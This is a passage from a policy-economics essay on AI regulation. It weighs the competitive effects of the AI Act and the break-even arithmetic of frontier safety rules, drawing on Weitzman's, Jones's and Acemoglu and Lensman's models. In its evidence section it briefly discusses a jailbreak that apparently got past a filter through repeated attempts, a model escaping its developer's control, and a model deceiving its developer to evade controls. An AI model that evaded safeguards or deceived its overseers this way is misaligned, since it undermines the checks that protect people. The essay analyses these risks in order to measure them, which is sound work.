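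Uneven enforcement could even favour small suppliers. Decarolis and Firullo describe small firms that don't comply with the GDPR and face little oversight, while larger competitors bear the full cost of compliance. Amazon, which funded them, would benefit if policymakers believed this, but the claim is plausible because regulators have limited staff and large firms are more visible. If the same happened under the AI Act, some small suppliers could undercut large ones by ignoring the rules, at least with customers who don't ask for compliance documents.

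### Telling the outcomes apart

A rise in large suppliers' market share wouldn't be enough to show which of these things had happened, because several of them would cause it. The table lists more specific signs:

| Possible outcome | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| Buyers choose large suppliers to feel legally safe | Small suppliers win fewer new contracts even when their products have the required documents |
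| Small suppliers can't afford to comply | They withdraw their products, but those that do comply win contracts as often as before |
| Standards favour incumbents | Small suppliers fail on requirements that have little to do with how accurate or safe a product is |
| Buyers overreact at first | Small suppliers' share recovers within a year or two, then falls again when regulators issue fines |
| Developers avoid a frontier threshold | Revenue or training compute bunches just below the limit |
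| Liability deters open releases | Open-weight developers stop releasing models in places with the rule but continue elsewhere |

Bunching below a threshold would keep some smaller developers independent, but it would also keep them small, and they are the firms most likely to challenge the leaders if they grew. Bunching would also be hard to distinguish from chance because only a handful of developers are near the limits, and two companies could both happen to have $480 million in revenue.

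Researchers could study the high-risk market more easily, because it has many more buyers and suppliers. Public hospitals and government agencies often publish their larger contracts, which would show who won them and at what price. Economists could compare CV-sorting or diagnostic tools with similar software that the Act doesn't cover, before and after the rules apply. If small suppliers lost market share only in the covered markets, the rules would be the likely cause.

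The price and quality of the tools would then show whether buyers were worse off. If large suppliers gained market share and raised their prices while their tools made as many mistakes as before, the rules would have weakened competition without improving the products. If the suppliers that disappeared were mostly those with the highest error rates, job applicants and patients could still be better off in a more concentrated market.

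## Can average innovation effects judge rules against catastrophe?

Studies of the GDPR count things that happen often enough to average, such as app launches, venture deals and sales of new products. Legislators write frontier rules mostly to prevent an event that has never happened. Over one year, such a rule is worth:

net value = (fall in the probability of a catastrophe × loss from a catastrophe) + other benefits − cost

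The GDPR studies mostly help estimate the last term. Some research also covers ordinary benefits such as privacy, but none of it estimates how likely an AI catastrophe is or how much a rule would reduce that probability. Knowing a frontier rule's exact cost would therefore not be enough to judge whether the rule is worth having.

### How much risk a rule has to remove

A rule's break-even risk reduction is the drop in the annual probability of a catastrophe that would offset the rule's cost, leaving other benefits aside. It equals the rule's annual cost divided by the loss the catastrophe would cause.

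Suppose the loss is $10 trillion. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety policy, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Charles Jones, 2025). At that value, the loss corresponds to a million deaths, somewhat fewer than the 1.3 million that Covid caused in the US.

| Rule | Assumed cost per year | Break-even fall in annual probability |
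|---|---|---|
| Safety plans and incident reports | $40 million | 1 in 250,000 |
| Extensive testing and audits | $1 billion | 1 in 10,000 |
| A 30-day wait before a major release | $4.4 billion | About 1 in 2,300 |
| Drastic limits on AI development | $1 trillion | 1 in 10, or 10 percentage points |

The $40 million figure assumes that eight developers spend $5 million each. The $4.4 billion figure assumes that each loses $550 million in sales to one delay a year, a loss that is too high for most of them.

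Better evidence about cost would rarely change anyone's judgment of the cheapest rule, which requires safety plans and incident reports. If the rule cost ten times as much as assumed, it would have to cut the annual probability of catastrophe by 1 in 25,000 instead of 1 in 250,000 to justify its cost. Hardly anyone has views about AI risk precise enough to accept the rule at one figure and reject it at the other.

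Evidence about cost can determine whether someone should support the drastic rule. If the rule costs $1 trillion a year, it has to cut the annual probability of a catastrophe by 10 percentage points to be worthwhile. Someone who puts that probability at 7% should reject the rule, because a 7% probability can't fall by 10 points. If a good study showed that the rule cost half as much, it would have to cut the probability by 5 points, and the same person might support it.

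Whether a rule breaks even depends as much on the size of the loss it might prevent as on its cost. For incidents at SB 53's $1 billion damage threshold, a $40 million law would have to cut the annual probability by 4 percentage points to break even. If everyone in the US died, the loss would be about $3,400 trillion at $10 million a life, and even the trillion-dollar rule would break even by cutting the probability by about 0.03 percentage points, or 1 in 3,400. So two people who agree on a rule's cost and effectiveness can still disagree about whether to adopt it if they have different disasters in mind.

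### What eight quiet years can show

If the annual probability of a catastrophe is p, the chance of eight years without one is (1 − p)⁸, which falls to 5% when p is about 31%. So at 95% confidence, eight years without a catastrophe rule out only annual probabilities above about 31%. Ruling out an annual probability of 1% would take about 300 years without one, and ruling out 0.1% about 3,000.

Even this arithmetic is too generous, because it assumes the probability is the same every year. AI models change quickly, so a year of experience with 2019 models is weak evidence about the danger of a model released in 2026.

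Averaging over firms can also hide the benefit of preventing a catastrophe that a single developer could cause. Leaving out any one of the 6,190 firms in the German innovation study would hardly have changed its results, which is a strength in a study of ordinary innovation but a weakness in judging rules against catastrophe. Suppose a rule costs each of 10,000 AI firms $10,000 a year, or $100 million in total, and stops one developer from releasing a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion loss. The expected benefit is $10 billion, 100 times the annual cost. A study of all 10,000 firms would find the average cost of $10,000 and, almost certainly, no sign of the benefit.

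The same goes for users. In slides from July 2025, Jones gives the example of someone who uses AI to design a virus ten times as lethal as Covid, with symptoms that take three weeks to appear. He notes that nuclear weapons are manageable because they are so rare. The harm depends on the most dangerous person who has access, so what the average user does with a chatbot is little help in estimating it.

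### Weitzman on the worst cases

Climate economists had a similar argument long before the current one about AI. Much of it concerns Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, and his idea of "fat-tailed" losses. A distribution has a fat tail if the probability of a loss falls only slowly as the loss gets larger. Here are two invented examples:

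| Loss | Probability, faster fall | Expected loss | Probability, slower fall | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion |
| $10 trillion | 1 in 20,000 | $500 million | 1 in 5,000 | $2 billion |
| $100 trillion | 1 in 400,000 | $250 million | 1 in 25,000 | $4 billion |

An analyst can ignore the most extreme cases without much error if their probability falls faster than their losses grow. If probability falls more slowly than losses grow, each more extreme case adds more to the expected loss than the one before, so the estimate depends on the most extreme case the analyst includes.

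Weitzman assumed that people are risk-averse, that they must use limited data to estimate how widely outcomes can vary, and that the damage has no known limit. Even if the true distribution is an ordinary bell curve, uncertainty about its spread fattens the tail of the distribution they should use. An extra unit of consumption also becomes more and more valuable as people approach ruin. In the model, this value rises faster than the probability of such losses falls.

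The result, which Weitzman called the dismal theorem, is that there is no upper limit on how much society should give up today to secure one more unit of consumption in the future. More data narrow the estimate, but no finite amount removes the problem, because the theorem is about outcomes that nobody has observed and observations are most informative about common ones.

To get a finite answer, Weitzman had to assume a value for the survival of civilisation. In his model, if a catastrophe that ends all life has probability q, and survival is worth V times a year's consumption per person, then with a standard degree of risk aversion the share of consumption worth paying to avoid it is

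qV / (1 + qV)

If q is 0.5%, society should pay up to 83% of its consumption when V is 1,000, but only up to 33% when V is 100, roughly the usual value for one person's life. Nobody knows which V is right for a civilisation.

Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen or so possible catastrophes comparable to climate change, although he found climate change more worrying. He was less concerned about asteroids, because astronomers know enough about orbits and past collisions to estimate the probability of a large impact. AI has no such record, so in this respect it is more like climate change than asteroids.

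But some fat tails are not fat enough to support his conclusion. *Testing the dismal theorem* applied a statistical test to estimates of the damage from carbon emissions. The estimates from two of three widely used climate models did not support the theorem, and those from the third did so only at low discount rates. Economists have no similarly established models of AI damage to test.

### Jones on growth and extinction

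*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) weighs the possible gains from AI against the risk of extinction. In its simple model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a constant annual risk of killing everyone. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. If the annual extinction risk is 1%, the expected loss from another year of AI is equivalent to 6% of consumption (1% × 6), which is less than the 10% gain, so the risk is worth taking. If the risk is 2%, the loss is 12%, and society should stop at once.

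As people become richer, a year of life becomes more valuable compared with extra consumption. At a 1% risk, society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

| Annual extinction risk | Risk aversion | Years of AI-driven growth | Consumption at the end | Total extinction risk accepted |
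|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 40 | 55 times as high | 33% |
| 1% | 2 | 4.5 | 57% higher | 4% |
| 1% | 3 | 2.4 | 27% higher | 2% |
| 2% | 1, 2 or 3 | 0 | Unchanged | 0% |

Jones says that his annual risks of 1% and 2% are "completely made up". He chose them to show how the trade-off works. In his example, doubling the risk can reduce the time AI is used from 40 years to zero.

Evidence about innovation would matter in this model, because halving the growth from AI has the same effect on the decision as doubling the risk. But Jones is asking whether to stop AI altogether, and stopping AI is like the trillion-dollar rule, for which cost evidence matters most.

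In his 2025 paper, he assumes that AI development continues and asks how much to spend on making it safer. Americans gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid pandemic, when they faced a mortality risk of about 0.3%. At the value usually placed on a life, sparing one person a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

In the main version of the model, AI poses a one-time 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of the part that can be eliminated. If future generations are given no weight, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

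Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. On average, the best level of spending was 8.1% of GDP a year, but it was zero in a third of the runs, mostly those in which the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. In the main version, the best level falls to zero if spending is one-fifth as effective.

### Acemoglu and Lensman on waiting to learn

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) lets society learn about the danger over time, which neither of Jones's papers does. In its model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be dangerous, and if it does, some sectors won't be able to switch back. The damage grows as the technology becomes more capable.

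A sector should switch when its gain from the new technology this year is greater than

probability that the technology is dangerous × chance that the disaster arrives this year if it is × chance of being unable to switch back × loss from being stuck

In their example, these probabilities start at 20%, 5% and 50%, so a sector that switches has a 0.5% chance per year of being stuck in a disaster. After eight years without a disaster, the 20% falls to about 14%, and after 20 years to about 8%. Eight such years are therefore only weak evidence of safety.

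As a result, society should adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption takes about 40 years. Under the model's formula, only about 3% of sectors should have switched after the first 20 years. If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years.

Faster growth can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly, because it makes the eventual damage larger and because a short delay gives up only a small share of the benefits when most of them lie far in the future. This holds only if the damage is at least as large as the output that the technology produces. For sectors with smaller potential damage, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

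In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt a new technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it causes. A government in the model can improve on this by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it has proved fairly safe. Acemoglu and Lensman see this result as support for the AI Act's approach to high-risk uses.

Their model is a weaker guide to frontier rules because it covers using a technology, not developing it. It also assumes that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people discover most dangers through use, they learn less by waiting, and a limited release may be better than none. The economists acknowledge this and leave it for later work.

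### Does a large stake show that a rule works?

William Nordhaus made this objection to Weitzman in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), pointing out that the dismal theorem does not model any policies. If an asteroid would destroy the Earth and nobody could deflect it, the size of the disaster would be no reason to spend money on deflection.

The same problem affects some calculations about AI. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, estimate that even at the very low end of experts' estimates of the risk, society should be willing to pay at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid an AI catastrophe. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. But their comparison assumes that the payment guarantees a good outcome, which no safety plan or audit can do, so the 10% is the value of a guarantee that isn't available. Jones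 avoids this mistake by including the effectiveness of spending, although he has to assume a value for it.

Supporters of cheap rules can reasonably answer that their rules don't have to work very well. A law that costs $40 million and prevents a $10 trillion loss once in 250,000 years breaks even. They can also argue that information has value before anyone knows what to do with it. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments should build the capacity to regulate AI now, because they may get detailed rules wrong if they impose them too early and may lose the chance to act if they wait too long. Reports to a state office provide a modest amount of that capacity. But however large the possible disaster, the reports prevent nothing if nobody reads them or would act on them.

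Another possibility is to let developers act freely and make them pay for any harm. The economist Joshua Gans finds that liability after the event works better than restrictions in advance in many of the scenarios he models. But a company can't pay more than it has, which limits what liability can do about a catastrophe. FutureSearch's central forecast put Anthropic's value at $1.09 trillion, so paying out its entire value would cover only about 11% of a $10 trillion loss. Liability could still deter a developer from risking a $1 billion accident.

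### Can invented probabilities justify anything?

Nordhaus also objects that Weitzman's kind of reasoning has absurd consequences. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth is 1 in 100 billion billion.

Weitzman replied to an earlier version of this critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He wrote that his basic ideas didn't depend on the particular mathematics, and that Nordhaus used the same kind of utility function in his own climate model. If that function gives extreme results, Nordhaus's results aren't secure either. In his original paper, Weitzman also rejected treating a small and uncertain probability as exactly zero. Someone who judges a frontier AI rule only by its effect on innovation is implicitly treating its risk reduction as zero, without arguing for it.

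Treating the loss from a catastrophe as finite avoids the asteroid problem. If the loss is $10 trillion, eliminating a 1 in a billion annual risk is worth only $10,000 a year. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism’s Limited Role* that governments should use this kind of ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which they think already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. They say democratic governments can't be guided by arguments that count all future generations, because those arguments would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

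This limits what a tiny probability can justify, but not what a larger, made-up one can. If a supporter says that a rule cuts the annual risk by 1 in 10,000, an opponent can reply that it also adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing a $10 trillion contest with China. The two claims cancel out, and neither comes from data. Anyone who uses such a number should say where it came from and how much it could change without changing the conclusion. The break-even figure helps because people can agree on whether a rule passes without agreeing on the exact risk.

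### What delay gives up

Jones provides the best argument against delay. In a second version of his 2023 model, AI brings a one-time risk of extinction and then raises growth to 10% a year. With a risk aversion of 2, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100, society should accept up to 29%. The limit rises because extra consumption matters less as people get richer, while a life saved by a cure directly offsets a life lost to a catastrophe.

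The same reasoning can be used to estimate the harm from a short delay. In the model, AI lowers the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, so postponing it for a year leads to the deaths of an additional 0.5% of the population. Jones counts that as equal to a 0.5% chance that everyone dies. For a 30-day delay, which the voluntary federal review allows, the figure is about 0.04% if every cure arrives 30 days later. Leaving growth aside, the review would be justified if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 1 in 2,400. That is a much larger reduction than safety plans would need to achieve, but a review that caught even one dangerous model could achieve it. A ten-year pause would have to cut the risk by about 5 percentage points.

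Jones notes that it may be best to delay AI until the risk is lower. A post that extends his model to such pauses, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, shows how easily the results can change. In August 2025 its author reported an error in the code that calculated the best length of a pause. The corrected results support a pause under some assumptions.

Faster technological progress could also lower existential risk by bringing safety technology sooner, according to research described in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025). That is a reason not to slow safety research, but a rule can delay a model's release while its developer continues to study it.

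The most difficult objection is that a delay may help less careful developers. Suppose the annual risk of catastrophe is 0.6%, with 0.4 percentage points from regulated developers and 0.2 from unregulated ones abroad. A rule cuts the risk from regulated developers to 0.3 points, but customers and investors move abroad, and the risk from unregulated developers rises to 0.35. The rule has then raised the total risk to 0.65%, so its break-even figure is irrelevant.

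Supporters can reply that this depends on how much the rule slows a developer down. SB 53 requires no wait before a release, so it gives customers little reason to leave. The power to block releases, which senators discussed in September 2026, could give them much more reason, depending on how often the government used it and how close foreign rivals were. A study showing that customers or engineers leave after a rule takes effect would be evidence about safety as well as competitiveness.

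### What can serve as evidence instead

Nobody can wait 3,000 years to measure a risk of 1 in 1,000, but researchers can break it into parts that they can study. For the deliberate misuse of a model, one simple breakdown is:

annual probability = serious attempts per year × chance that the model gives real help × chance that its safeguards fail × chance that the attempt then causes a catastrophe

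With two attempts a year and chances of 10%, 50% and 1%, the annual probability is 1 in 1,000. A rule that halved the failure rate of safeguards would lower it to 1 in 2,000. If a catastrophe caused a loss of $10 trillion, that reduction would justify a cost of up to $5 billion a year. These numbers are invented, but measurements could replace some of them, unlike the overall probability. The risk of a model escaping its developer's control would need a different breakdown.

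Model evaluations can show whether a model gives real help with dangerous tasks and how often its safeguards fail. For example, researchers can give one group of volunteers a model and another only a search engine, then compare how well they do on a harmless task that resembles a step in making a weapon. Repeating the test with and without a safeguard would show how much the safeguard helps. But evaluations can't measure how many people will try to misuse the model, and a tester who fails to get a dangerous answer may have used the wrong method.

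Near misses are more common than catastrophes, so researchers can count them. Suppose developers record 20 serious safeguard failures a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe. If a rule cuts the failures to ten a year, it lowers the annual probability of a catastrophe by 1 in 1,000. A fall from 40 failures in the two years before the rule to 20 in the two years after it would be hard to explain by chance. Researchers would still have to judge the 1 in 10,000 figure, but they could observe everything else.

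The jailbreak behind the withdrawal of Fable 5 may have been a near miss of this kind. Anthropic's filter stops it more than 99% of the time, but may reduce the risk by much less than 99%. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting through, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, unless the developer notices and closes the account. An attacker can also look for a different jailbreak, since the filter was designed for only this one.

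Incident records will improve as the new laws take effect, but they will leave out many near misses. Under SB 53, most kinds of critical safety incident involve actual death, injury or other harm. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls in a way that clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe. A serious jailbreak that hurts nobody could therefore go unreported. California could fix this by requiring confidential reports of such failures, as aviation authorities do for near collisions. The new requirement would raise the number of recorded incidents even if the real number were falling, and researchers would have to account for that.

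**Expert elicitation**, a structured way of asking specialists for probabilities, can provide estimates of quantities that nobody can measure. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the exact question. Estimates that can double with a change of wording aren't precise enough to decide on a rule near its break-even point. They also concern the total risk, while a legislator needs to know how much a particular rule would reduce it.

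A more useful survey would describe one rule, such as independent audits, and ask experts how much it would change each part of the breakdown. It could also ask for predictions that researchers can check within a year, such as how many safeguard failures developers will report. Legislators could then give more weight to the experts who predicted well, although those experts may be no better than others at predicting a catastrophe.
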